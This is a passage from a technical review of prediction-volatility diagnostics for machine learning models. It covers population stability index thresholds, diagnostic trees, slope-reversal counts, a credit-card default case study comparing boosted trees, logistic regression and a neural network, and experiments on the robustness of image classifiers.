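No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index is zero only if both groups have the same share in every bin. The variables with the highest PSI are the ones to investigate, but the analyst has to look at the shares to see whether the volatile customers have small or large bills.

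Banks mostly use PSI to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones used to build a model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional thresholds, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. Neither rule is well suited to comparing volatile and stable observations, because neither accounts for the size of the groups.

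The index also becomes infinite if a bin contains members of one group and none of the other. A single stable customer with a rare payment status can cause this, as happened for several variables in the credit data. Merging rare bins solves the problem. So does using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each group with the average of the two and never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the example, the overlap is $0.4+0.2=0.6$, so 60% of the two distributions coincide. This is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.72.

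The choice between 5% and 10% matters most when the unstable region is small. A region with 2% of the customers can make up 40% of the worst 5% but only 20% of the worst 10%, so using the worst 5% gives a clearer contrast, though also a noisier one.

### Every model has a worst 10%

Even if volatility had nothing to do with any of the variables, the two groups would differ a little by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of PSI in that case. With $B$ bins and groups of $m$ and $n$ observations, it is approximately

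$$\text{PSI}\sim\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big)\chi^2_{B-1},$$

where $\chi^2_{B-1}$ is a chi-square variable with a mean of $B-1$. The smaller group dominates the bracket. For ten bins and a worst group of 10%, the formula gives:

| Observations | In the worst 10% | Average PSI by chance | PSI exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
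| 4,000 | 400 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With 500 observations, an irrelevant variable can easily exceed the traditional limit of 0.25. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend having at least 400 observations in the smaller group before relying on the approximation. If that group is the worst 10%, the full sample needs at least 4,000 observations.

The formula also implies that a ranking by PSI favours variables with many bins. With 1,000 observations, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.01 for a variable with two categories and 0.21 for one with 20 bins. A permutation test corrects for this by giving each variable its own benchmark. The analyst shuffles the volatility scores among the observations and recomputes each variable's PSI, perhaps 1,000 times. Recording the highest PSI across all variables in each shuffle also corrects for testing many variables. Without this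 correction, a search through 20 independent, irrelevant variables would find at least one "significant" at the 5% level 64% of the time.

A statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

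A more basic problem is that PSI depends only on the order of the volatility scores. Suppose a very smooth model has scores between 0.0010 and 0.0012, and the highest ones all belong to customers with small bills. The PSI for the bill will be very high even though every customer's prediction is stable. In the credit data, the latest bill had a higher PSI for the logistic regression than for the boosted trees, although the logistic regression was the more stable model. Before interpreting any PSI, the analyst should therefore check that the worst group's volatility is large enough to affect a decision.

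### Fitting a tree to the scores

A diagnostic tree uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It is an ordinary decision tree that predicts each observation's volatility from the input variables. At each step, the algorithm tries every variable and every cut point and chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. For a split into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$ observations with mean volatilities $\bar v_L$ and $\bar v_R$, the reduction is

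$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}(\bar v_L-\bar v_R)^2,$$

so the best splits separate large groups with very different volatilities. The algorithm then splits each group again. The final groups, or leaves, come with descriptions such as "latest bill below 3,000 and last payment above 1,500".

Suppose 1,000 observations have an average volatility of 0.02, and one leaf contains 80 of them with an average of 0.11. The leaf's share of the total volatility is

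$$\frac{80\times0.11}{1000\times0.02}=\frac{8.8}{20}=44\%.$$

The other 920 observations average only 0.012. Fixing this region, which has 8% of the customers, could remove almost half of the model's volatility.

Squaring the errors makes the tree sensitive to extreme scores. If one observation has a volatility of 0.60 and the others have 0.02, separating it reduces the squared error by 0.34. Separating a region of 80 observations with a volatility of 0.08 from 920 with 0.02 reduces it by only 0.26. If both patterns occur in the same data and a single cut can isolate the extreme observation, the tree will make that cut first. Requiring at least 50 observations in every leaf would prevent that cut.

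Software for finding regions where a model makes errors uses similar trees. Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici (2021), in *FreaAI*, describe an IBM tool that fits trees to a model's right and wrong answers, using one, two or three variables at a time. One model predicted people's income from census data with about 85% accuracy. The tool found that accuracy was about 67% for people in one class of employment who worked 40 to 43 hours a week. They also tried clustering, but it was hard to explain to users which variables distinguished a low-accuracy cluster from the rest of the data.

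Trees and PSI can both miss a region that depends on a combination of variables. Suppose the volatile customers are young people with large bills and old people with small ones, in equal numbers. Age and bill size may each have the same distribution in the volatile group as in the rest, in which case both have a PSI of zero and no first split on either variable reduces the error. A tree that uses only these two variables has a better chance of finding the region than one that uses twenty, because whichever variable it splits on first, it can split on the other next.

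An exhaustive search avoids the problem but takes more computation. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, compared a tree with a search through all combinations of values, starting with the simplest. They planted errors in artificial data by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen groups, some of which overlapped. The search located the groups more accurately, partly because the leaves of a tree cannot overlap. The test favoured the search somewhat, since the planted groups had exactly the form it looks for. Chung and colleagues note that their method works with any score, so an analyst could use volatility instead of error.

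### Splits that fit noise

The tree chooses each cut point because it makes two groups look different, so the observed difference usually exaggerates the true one. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) simulated datasets of 200 observations and ten variables with known true means, fitted trees with up to three levels, and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the two sides of each split. The intervals contained the true difference 83% of the time at the first level, 41% at the second and 55% at the third. An analyst who treats the groups in such a tree as if they had been chosen in advance will often be wrong about the lower splits.

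The simplest remedy is to fit the tree to half of the observations, sort the other half into the same leaves and compute their mean volatility in each leaf. If the leaf that averaged 0.11 has 80 observations in the second half, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the standard error of the new mean is about 0.009. A new mean of 0.10 would confirm the region, while a mean of 0.03 would show that most of the original difference came from chance. The same check works for PSI.

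Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* that when the data are split, the tree is less accurate because it is grown on fewer observations, and some leaves may have no held-out observations. They instead add a little random noise when choosing the tree's splits, then correct for that choice mathematically, so they can use all the data both to grow the tree and to estimate the leaf means. In a simulation, another method that splits the information in the data needed intervals almost twice as wide to achieve similar accuracy. But the correction assumes that scores vary normally around the leaf means with equal spread, and volatility scores are usually skewed. Holding out data also loses less for volatility than for error, because a bank can compute volatility even for customers whose outcomes it doesn't know.

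Neither half should come from the data used to train the model. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so a model's mistakes there are a poor guide to its mistakes on new cases. Volatility measured on training data may also be misleading, because an overfitted surface may bend around individual training observations, making its steepness there different from its steepness at a new customer's inputs.

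Even a region that passes the check can suggest the wrong explanation. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that when software finds a group on which a model does badly, the model often does well on the complete group that a person would have in mind. If the leaf contains customers with bills below 3,000 and payments above 1,500, the analyst should compute the volatility for all customers with small bills before reporting that the model is unstable for them. Leaves can also stretch far into sparse parts of the data, a fault that *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* (2021) reports for error-based trees. Any model's predictions are unreliable in those parts, and few customers may be affected.

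### Correlated variables and one-variable tests

If the latest bill causes the instability, earlier bills will also have a high PSI, because they are closely correlated with it. The tree may split on an earlier bill instead. Prakash R and colleagues warn about such proxies.

One way to detect proxies is to hold a variable fixed while choosing the worst group. PiML's *Resilience*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing models, describes this for groups chosen by error. To hold the latest bill fixed, the analyst divides the customers into bins by their latest bill and takes the worst 10% within each bin. This forces the PSI of the latest bill to be near zero, so the informative result is the PSI of the other variables. If the PSI of the earlier bills also falls to near zero, they were probably proxies for the latest bill. If it stays high, they have a separate connection with the volatility.

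Perturbing one variable at a time is more direct. If the prediction doesn't move when only the earlier bill changes, the model isn't sensitive to that bill near this customer. With independent noise and a small budget, the gradient formula from earlier also implies that the squares of the one-variable volatilities add up:

$$\text{rPPV}^2\approx\sum_j \text{rPPV}_{(j)}^2,$$

where $\text{rPPV}_{(j)}$ is the volatility when only variable $j$ changes. If a customer's volatility is 0.04 for the latest bill and 0.03 for the last payment, the total is $\sqrt{0.0016+0.0009}=0.05$, and the bill accounts for 64% of the squared volatility. Correlated noise breaks this rule, and so do jumps and bends in the surface.

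A variable can help to locate an unstable region even when small changes to it don't move the prediction. Suppose a model's prediction is very sensitive to the latest bill, but only for customers under 25. Changing a 22-year-old's age by a few months does nothing, so the one-variable volatility of age is zero. Age still belongs in the description of the region, and PSI or a tree will identify it. The one-variable test shows which input moves the prediction, while PSI and the tree show which customers are affected.

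### Comparing volatility with the average response

Prakash R and colleagues next plot the one-variable volatility of every observation against the variable's value. If all the high scores lie near a bill of 5,000, something changes in the model there. To see what, they compare this plot with a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of one variable:

$$\text{PD}_j(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i\text{ with variable }j\text{ set to }z).$$

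To find the plot's height at 5,000, the analyst sets every customer's latest bill to 5,000, leaves their other data unchanged and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other amounts traces a curve.

If the curve is steep where volatility is high, the model has learned a transition, and a subject expert can judge whether that transition is reasonable. In the icy road example, the curve would fall steeply around 0°C, and the high volatility there would not need fixing. Prakash R and colleagues add that if two models perform about equally well and both capture the expected response, the more volatile one is less robust.

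A flat curve does not rule out a transition, because opposite movements can cancel in the average. Suppose that at a bill of 5,000 the prediction jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 for half the customers and falls from 0.30 to 0.10 for the other half. The partial dependence plot stays at 0.20, although every customer near that point is volatile. Separate curves for a few individual customers would show these jumps and falls. The plot also gives every customer the same bill, which creates customers who could not exist, such as one with a bill of 300,000 and a credit limit of 20,000. Hooker and Mentch found the same weakness in shuffling.

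### Counting reversals of slope

Real relationships rarely change direction repeatedly within a tiny range. Prakash R and colleagues therefore count "monotone violations", places where the prediction switches between rising and falling as one variable increases within an observation's neighbourhood. They expect at most one in a robust model. They attribute high volatility without any violations to justified sensitivity.

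To count these reversals, the analyst sorts the perturbed copies by the variable's value and looks at how the prediction changes from one copy to the next. If the predictions are 0.12, 0.12, 0.15, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.16, the nonzero changes are +0.03, −0.02 and +0.03. The sign changes twice, so there are two reversals.

Prakash R and colleagues describe the count as the number of times the surface "has a change in its second derivative". But whether a curve is monotone depends on the sign of its first derivative, or slope, while the second derivative shows whether the slope is increasing or decreasing. For example, $x^2$ falls and then rises, although its second derivative is 2 everywhere, and $x^3$ never falls, although its second derivative changes sign at zero. Anyone who programs the test from the paper's wording could therefore get a different count.

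Some simple cases show what each count can detect. The jump in the table is smoothed because a sharp jump has no second derivative where it occurs.

| Shape of the prediction | Justified? | Reversals of slope | Sign changes of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shape that matches the real relation | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Bump where the real relation is flat | No | 1 | 2 |
| S-shaped rise that matches the real relation | Yes | 0 | 1 |
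| Single jump where the real relation is flat | No | 0 | 1 |

Electricity demand, for instance, is high on both cold and hot days, so a good model of it has a U-shape with one reversal, the same number as an unwanted bump. The spurious jump has no reversals, so it would pass as justified sensitivity under the rule above, even though such jumps are a typical fault of boosted trees. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, while a high count is better evidence of a fault, provided the reversals are large enough to matter. The sum of all the movements minus the net change measures their size. In the example with six predictions, the total movement is 0.08 and the net change is 0.04, so the remaining 0.04 is movement back and forth. Like the count, this measure is zero for a single jump.

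Observed outcomes can help determine whether a jump in the prediction is real when its shape does not show this. Suppose the prediction jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 at a bill of 5,000. The bank compares 400 customers just below that amount with 400 otherwise similar customers just above it and finds default rates of 19% and 21%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the true default rate almost certainly does not jump by 20 points, and the model is wrong. The test requires enough customers with known outcomes near the jump, which a small region may not have.

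### Using real neighbours instead of random noise

In the textbook chapter *Local-diagnostics Plots*, Biecek and Burzykowski check stability around an observation using real observations that resemble it, usually about 20, rather than generated noise. By default, they measure resemblance with Gower's distance, which averages the differences over all the variables. For a numeric variable, the difference is a fraction of the variable's range, and for a categorical one it is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they don't.

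Each neighbour has a ceteris-paribus profile, a curve of the model's prediction as one variable changes and the neighbour's other values stay the same. The partial dependence plot is the average of these profiles over the whole dataset. If the neighbours' profiles are close together, the predictions are probably stable, and if they are parallel, the variable has the same effect for all the neighbours. A plot of the neighbours' profiles can also show each neighbour's residual, the actual outcome minus the prediction.

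Biecek and Burzykowski use the example of a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It predicts a 25% chance of survival for Henry, a 47-year-old man in first class. The age profiles of Henry and ten neighbours lie fairly close together, which they take as a sign of stability. For another passenger, Johnny D, the profiles are far apart, which they take as a sign of potential instability.

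However, profiles can be close together and still be steep. If the profiles of ten boys coincide and all drop from 0.6 to 0.2 at the age of 16, a small error in a boy's recorded age could change his prediction by 0.4. Volatility would detect this drop. Profiles may also be far apart because the neighbours really differ, for instance if one travelled with family and another alone. In sparse regions, even the nearest neighbours may be very different people. The distance used to find neighbours also doesn't account for how much each variable affects the model's predictions.

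Real neighbours are useful because their outcomes are known and their combinations of values are possible. Biecek and Burzykowski use the outcomes to compare the residuals of Henry's 100 nearest neighbours with those of everyone else. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between two distributions, gives a p-value of about $4\times10^{-10}$. But the distributions can differ even if every predicted probability is correct. Passengers with a predicted survival chance of 25% have residuals of 0.75 if they survived and −0.25 if they died, while those with a chance of 90% have residuals of 0.10 or −0.90. A fairer test would check whether the neighbours' average residual is near zero.

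Biecek and Burzykowski acknowledge that their plots are complex and lack an objective measure of quality, so they recommend the plots mainly for exploration. Volatility scores can cover thousands of observations automatically, so it makes sense to use them first to find an unstable region and then draw the profiles of a few customers in it.

### Reading error and volatility together

Knowing whether the model is also inaccurate in an unstable region helps to determine what to do about it:

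| | Low volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | The model works well here and needs no repair. | The response may be justified. Check how precise the inputs are, and review decisions close to the threshold. |
| **High error** | The model is consistently wrong. Look for a missing variable, too simple a model or faulty outcome data. | Overfitting or a lack of data is likely. Repair this region first, and have people review its decisions until then. |

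The icing road belongs in the top right cell. In any region where half the customers default, a model that predicts a 22% default risk for everyone belongs in the bottom left cell.

The table works better for regions than for single customers. If a customer with a true risk of 10% defaults, the error is large even if the model correctly predicted 10%. Error and volatility also rise together when predictions are correct, because the expected squared error of a correct predicted probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, and the volatility of a logistic regression is proportional to the same quantity. A perfectly accurate logistic regression would therefore seem to have high error and high volatility for every customer with a predicted probability near 0.5.

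To avoid this, the analyst can compare the actual squared error in a region with the average of $p(1-p)$ there. Suppose every customer in a region has a true risk of 0.3, but a jagged surface predicts 0.1 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half. The average prediction is right, but the comparison reveals the fault because the squared error is 0.25, whereas it would average 0.17 if the predictions of 0.1 and 0.5 were correct.

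PiML's *Robustness* describes a test that perturbs only the 30% of observations with the largest errors and tracks how much worse the model does on them. Because it selects observations by error alone, the test covers the bottom row of the table but misses the cell of customers whose predictions are accurate but volatile. A small recording error could reverse the decisions about these customers.

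Volatility is also available sooner than error. A bank can compute volatility on the day a customer applies, but it can't measure error until it knows the outcome. A lender that defines default as three missed payments in 12 months, as du Pisanie and colleagues do, has to wait a year. Until then, the bank has to estimate each region's error from earlier customers, who may not be representative. It will never observe whether the applicants it turns down would have repaid.

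## A case study on credit-card default

The study that introduced prediction volatility also gives the fullest example of the diagnosis just described. Prakash R and colleagues, who work in model risk management at Wells Fargo, trained three models on the same credit-card data. They found that the boosted trees (XGBoost) were the most volatile under small perturbations of the numeric variables, then tried to find out why.

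The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) and cover 30,000 customers in Taiwan. They include each customer's bill, payment and repayment status for each month from April to September 2005. The other five variables are credit limit, age, sex, education and marital status, and the outcome is whether the customer defaulted the next month. A repayment status of −1 means the customer paid on time, and 1 to 9 give the months of delay. The data also contain the codes 0 and −2, which the repository's description does not define.

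The boosted trees had the highest test AUC (0.778, against 0.765 for the neural network and 0.745 for the logistic regression) but also the widest gap (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.008). The group sizes implied by one of the study's tables suggest a test set of 6,000 customers, which would give each test AUC a standard error of about 0.008. Chance could therefore explain the logistic regression's gap but is unlikely to explain the gap for the trees. The trees' lead over the network (0.013) is also less certain than their lead over the logistic regression (0.033).

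The logistic regression and the trees both relied most on the latest repayment status, the latest bill and the credit limit. The trees relied more on the payment amounts than the other two models did.

### Which customers are most volatile

Prakash R and colleagues perturbed the numeric variables of each test customer 100 times at a budget of 2%. They then compared the most volatile 10% of customers with the rest, under both equal and adaptive noise. The table gives the PSI of five of the 20 numeric variables.

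| Variable | Logistic regression, equal | Boosted trees, equal | Neural network, equal | Logistic regression, adaptive | Boosted trees, adaptive | Neural network, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest bill (September) | 2.01 | 1.51 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| June bill | 1.99 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| August payment | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Latest repayment status | infinite | 0.77 | infinite | 4.83 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
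| Age | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For the boosted trees under equal noise, the latest bill has the highest finite PSI. The other five bills have slightly lower PSIs, from 1.00 to 1.31, as expected from such closely correlated variables. With ten bins and groups of 600 and 5,400 customers, chance alone would produce a PSI above 0.03 only 5% of the time. All six bills are far above that level, and age is right at it.

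Under adaptive noise, the latest repayment status ranks first, followed by the June bill. This is probably because adaptive noise hardly changes small bills, whereas a repayment status can only change in whole steps. Where this model appears volatile therefore depends on which of the two designs is used.

The latest bill has an even higher PSI, 2.01, for the logistic regression. That model uses the bill directly as an input, so its response to the bill cannot be jagged. Under equal noise, its most volatile customers are roughly those with predictions nearest 0.5, so the high PSI probably means only that these customers have unusual bills, not that the model has a fault there.

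### One customer makes the index infinite

Of the 36 PSI values for repayment status (six months, three models and two kinds of noise), 19 are infinite. Four of these are for the boosted trees under equal noise. Taken literally, they would rank four repayment statuses above the latest bill.

Prakash R and colleagues publish the full calculation for one of them, the April status. The shares imply that only one customer in the test set was five months late in April and that this customer was not among the 600 most volatile. Merging the five-month and four-month bins lowers the PSI from infinity to 0.85, which is below the PSI for any of the six bills.

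The finite part of the calculation is more informative. In the volatile group, 88% of customers had code 0 for April, compared with 51% of the rest. About 16% of customers with code 0 were in the volatile group, compared with 2.6% of the others. But code 0 covers more than half of all customers, which is too broad a region to repair. The code also has no published definition, so it is hard to say what these customers have in common.

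### A jagged response and a sharp transition

Perturbing one variable at a time helps to separate the effect of the latest bill from that of its proxies. Prakash R and colleagues found that the latest bill by itself was a strong source of volatility for the boosted trees, which were much more volatile in this variable than the other two models under both kinds of noise. The payment amounts also added volatility specifically to the trees. The team chose the latest bill and the August payment to examine more closely.

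In the partial dependence plot for the latest bill, the trees' predictions reverse direction many times as the bill increases. The neural network learned a similar overall response with few or no reversals. Most customers have small bills, and in that range the trees were more volatile than the other models, even under adaptive noise.

The comparison with the network is the study's best evidence of a real fault, because it shows that a model can capture the broad relation without the reversals. The evidence is not conclusive, since the trees also ranked customers better than the network did and some of the bends could be real. Comparing actual default rates on either side of the largest jumps would help settle this, but the study does not include that analysis.

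The trees' plot for the August payment has a sharp transition, and volatility is high around it. Under equal noise, the customers with scores above 0.1 also had many slope reversals. Prakash R and colleagues therefore attribute the high scores to both sensitivity and lack of robustness.

Adaptive noise greatly reduced the number of reversals near the transition because smaller perturbations cross fewer of the trees' cut points, not because the model had become smoother. A count of reversals therefore means little without the size of the neighbourhood. Customers with small payments still had higher volatility under the trees than under the other models.

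The latest repayment status did not get the same treatment, although it was the leading variable under adaptive noise. Leaving it out is defensible, because another month of delay is a good reason to predict a higher risk, and the variable's PSI was even higher for the other two models. But the response to this variable can have faults too. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained a different XGBoost model on the same data and found what he considers spurious dips in its predictions as the latest repayment status got worse.

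### Scores without units

Whether any of this could affect a borrower depends on what a score of 0.1 means, and the study does not give the units. The average scores can hardly be changes in predicted probability. At a 5% budget, the logistic regression's average volatility was 0.42 under equal, correlated noise. Yet its log-loss is only about 0.07 lower than that of a model that predicts the average default rate for everyone. If its probabilities are roughly calibrated, so that about 20% of the customers with a predicted risk of 20% default, Pinsker's inequality limits their standard deviation to about

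$$\sqrt{0.07/2}\approx0.19.$$

Even replacing each customer with another chosen at random would then change the prediction by at most $\sqrt2\times0.19\approx0.27$ (root mean square). Noise of 5% should change it much less.

The scores could be percentage points or changes in log-odds. If they are percentage points, a score of 0.1 would almost never reverse a decision. If they are changes in log-odds, the same score means a change of about 1.7 percentage points for a customer with a 22% risk, which could reverse a decision close to the threshold. Prakash R and colleagues dismiss some of the network's reversals because the scores there are below 0.008. That is reasonable for comparing the network with the trees, but neither number measures how many customers might get a different decision.

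### Why they still preferred the boosted trees

Prakash R and colleagues recommend the boosted trees. The trees had the highest AUC on the original test data and kept it when the data were noisy. Across the 100 sets of equal noise, their AUC also varied the least. The logistic regression was more stable under numeric noise but predicted less well.

The trees were also the most stable model when only the categories changed. They had the lowest average volatility at every budget, and the network had the highest. In another test, all the variables changed together, with a budget for categories five times as large as the one for numbers. The network was again the most volatile model at every budget, and the trees became more stable than the logistic regression at larger budgets.

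This is a sensible argument for choosing one model for all customers. The argument is weaker than it looks when the trees are compared with the logistic regression, because they overtake the regression only at larger budgets and with the help of the category changes, which depend on a debatable measure of distance.

The argument also relies on averages, but in the diagnosis the trees' extra volatility was concentrated among customers with small bills and payments. A bank could accept the recommendation and still have people review those customers' applications when the prediction is near the threshold.

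### A repair that nobody has tested

Prakash R and colleagues suggest that monotonicity constraints, where they apply, might make the trees more robust. Such a constraint prevents the prediction from falling, or from rising, as a chosen variable increases. They did not train a constrained model, so the study has no evidence that the constraints improve robustness.

The constraints would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit datasets. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.8%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.3%. A loss of that size would reduce the Wells Fargo model's AUC from 0.778 to about 0.772, still above the other two models. Constraints in the wrong direction lowered AUC by 5.6%.

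Some of the 0.8% may have been avoidable. One of Koklev's nine constraints requires the predicted risk for single customers to be at least as high as for otherwise identical married ones. But Prakash R and colleagues report default rates of 21.2% for single customers and 23.5% for married ones. Another constraint requires the predicted risk for the education category "others" to be at least as high as for high school, although the default rate is 7.7% for "others" and 25.6% for high school. These are simple averages, so the relations could be different once the other variables are held fixed.

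The bigger problem is that Koklev constrained the credit limit, education, marital status and the six repayment statuses, but none of the bills or payments. He left a variable unconstrained if the evidence about the direction of its effect was ambiguous. A large bill may mean that the customer is heavily in debt, or that they spend a lot and can afford to. If the true relation has no single direction, a constraint would remove real bends along with the false ones. Constraints may therefore be least suitable for the variable in which the trees were most jagged.

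Constraints also remove only reversals, so a false jump in the permitted direction could remain. A constraint can also change how much a model relies on a variable. PiML's *Build Robust Models with Monotonicity Constraints* trains boosted trees on simulated credit data with and without a constraint on the account balance. The balance's importance is 16.8% without the constraint and 32.5% with it. A model that relies more on a variable could become more volatile in it, even with no reversals. The example compares the models' performance on perturbed data, which does not show whether this happens. Retraining the Wells Fargo trees with constraints and recomputing each customer's volatility would test it directly.

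### No answer key and no replication

Nobody knows which regions of the Taiwanese data are truly unstable, because nobody knows each customer's real probability of default. Yeh and Lien (2009) had the same problem in the original study of these data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, they had to estimate the real probabilities with a new smoothing method before they could judge the predicted ones. Such estimates can show whether a model is right on average for groups of similar customers, but they are too coarse to show whether a single small step in the model's response to the bill amount is real.

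So the diagnosis may have missed some unstable regions and flagged some stable ones, and neither kind of error can be counted. Prakash R and colleagues also don't report checking the volatile groups on new customers, or any results from retrained models. A different random seed might have moved the jagged parts of the response to other bill amounts.

No published study appears to have repeated the volatility analysis on other data, but later work on credit models addresses related questions. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) uses the same customers and three kinds of boosted trees, but it looks for groups that a model ranks badly rather than volatile ones. PiML's perturbation test of a neural network on these data also measures performance rather than volatility. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines how much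 explanations vary among 100 XGBoost models of credit-card default.

Two further studies suggest that a model can score well on clean data and still behave badly. *Metamorphic testing and exploration for machine learning credit* (2025) checks whether credit models follow the input-output relations a lender would expect. Random forests broke these relations most often of the three model types it compares, and the usual performance measures did not reveal this. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), the AUC of a model of peer-to-peer loans fell from 0.905 on clean data to 0.856 under an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the share of defaulters it caught fell from 76% to 51%. These figures describe a whole model under deliberate attack, so they don't show which borrowers are at risk from ordinary errors.

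In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide the closest support for the jagged bill response. They define a glitch as a place where the prediction rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, within a small range of one variable. They searched 15 tree models from other fields and found glitches in almost all of them. In a breast cancer model, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then recovered as cells became slightly more deformed. Three oncologists independently judged this an anomaly. Reversals like those in the Wells Fargo model are therefore common in boosted trees. Their search is also more thorough than counting reversals among 100 random perturbations, because it can find the largest glitch anywhere in the model, though it sometimes runs out of time.

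Chandra and colleagues also propose a way to tell justified changes of class from unjustified ones. If training cases near the observation have different outcomes, they count the change as anticipated. They counted 35 of one model's 258 changes as anticipated and 137 as unanticipated. The other 86 had too few training cases nearby to judge.

The rule would not work well for credit. With a default rate of 22%, any five customers with the same risk have a 71% chance of including both a defaulter and a non-defaulter, so an analyst using the rule would excuse most faults wherever there are enough data to apply it. Simulated customers would make a better test. The analyst would choose the true default probabilities, train the three models on the simulated outcomes and check whether the volatility scores identify the places where each model's predicted probability changes sharply but the true probability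 does not.

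## Controlled experiments on image and language models

In the credit study, there was no way to check which jumps in the model's predictions were justified. Such checks are easier with images and text, where some changes to the input clearly leave the correct answer the same. A photograph of a bird still shows a bird after a ten-degree tilt, and relabeling the options of a multiple-choice question from letters to numbers doesn't change which option is correct. If a change like this turns a model's right answer into a wrong one, the model has made a mistake.

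### Tilted and shifted pictures

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, trained nine models, one for each pairing of three kinds of neural network (ResNet, VGG and Wide ResNet) with three sets of small images: the CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). They altered every image many times by rotating it up to 30 degrees either way and shifting it up to three pixels, about a tenth of its width, in each direction.

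Their score, neighbour accuracy, is the share of an image and its altered versions that the model classifies correctly. For an image $x_0$ with true class $y$ and altered versions $x_1,\dots,x_m$, it is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\text{class}(x_k)=y\}.$$

If the model is right about the original and four of five altered versions, the score is 5/6, or 83%. Zhong and colleagues called an image weak if its score was below 0.75, and repeated the analysis with a cutoff of 0.50. The ranges below cover the three networks. The last column is calculated from the counts they published for their detectors.

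| Images | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions | Weak images (cutoff 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89–91% | 69–76% | 36–51% |
| SVHN | 95% | 78–81% | 27–34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93–94% | 61–64% | 63–71% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks were about 90% accurate, yet on average 42% of the test images were weak, and 20% were weak even at the lower cutoff. Only about 10% of the original images were misclassified, so at least about 32% were images that the network classified correctly but got wrong in more than a quarter of their versions.

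The clothing models were more accurate than the CIFAR-10 models but had many more weak images. Zhong and colleagues shifted the CIFAR-10 training images at random by up to two pixels but trained the clothing models only on unaltered pictures, in which a shirt is always upright. This difference probably explains the extra weak images, because a 30-degree rotation is a large change for the clothing models. Part of this result is therefore closer to distribution shift than to instability under small changes.

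Neighbour accuracy also mixes instability with error. If a network classifies every version of a frog image as a cat, the image's neighbour accuracy is 0, but its flip probability is also 0 because the prediction never changes.

### Weak images lie between classes

A network's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, from which the last layer picks a class. Zhong and colleagues took the median features of each class as its centre. For each image, they then calculated

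$$r=\frac{\text{distance to the centre of its own class}}{\text{distance to the nearest other centre}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the image is typical of its class, and a ratio of 1 means it is equally far from two classes. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio averaged 0.80 for weak images and 0.56 for strong ones. The difference exceeded a Cohen's $d$ of 0.5, the usual threshold for a medium effect, in 17 of 18 comparisons (nine models at two cutoffs).

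This is consistent with weak images lying close to a decision boundary, but the evidence is partly circular. A misclassified image usually lies nearer to another class's centre and also tends to have low neighbour accuracy, so the model's errors account for some of the difference. Repeating the comparison with only correctly classified images would remove this effect.

The networks also tended to assign the altered versions of a weak image to several different classes. One network classified only 49% of the altered versions of one bird image correctly and labelled others as an aeroplane, a cat or a dog.

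### Two detectors

Zhong and colleagues used these two patterns to build detectors that flag weak images when the true class is unknown.

The feature detector is a small neural network that reads an image's features and predicts whether the image is weak. To train it, the researchers altered each training image 50 times, calculated its neighbour accuracy and labelled it weak or strong. Once trained, the detector needs no altered versions of a new image, but it needs access to the model's internals.

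The sampling detector needs only the model's predicted classes. It makes 15 altered versions of a new image and calculates the Simpson index, $\lambda=\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of versions that the model puts in class $i$. The index is 1 if all the versions get the same class. If two of five versions go to one class, two to another and one to a third, the index is $0.16+0.16+0.04=0.36$. The detector labels the image as weak if the index is low.

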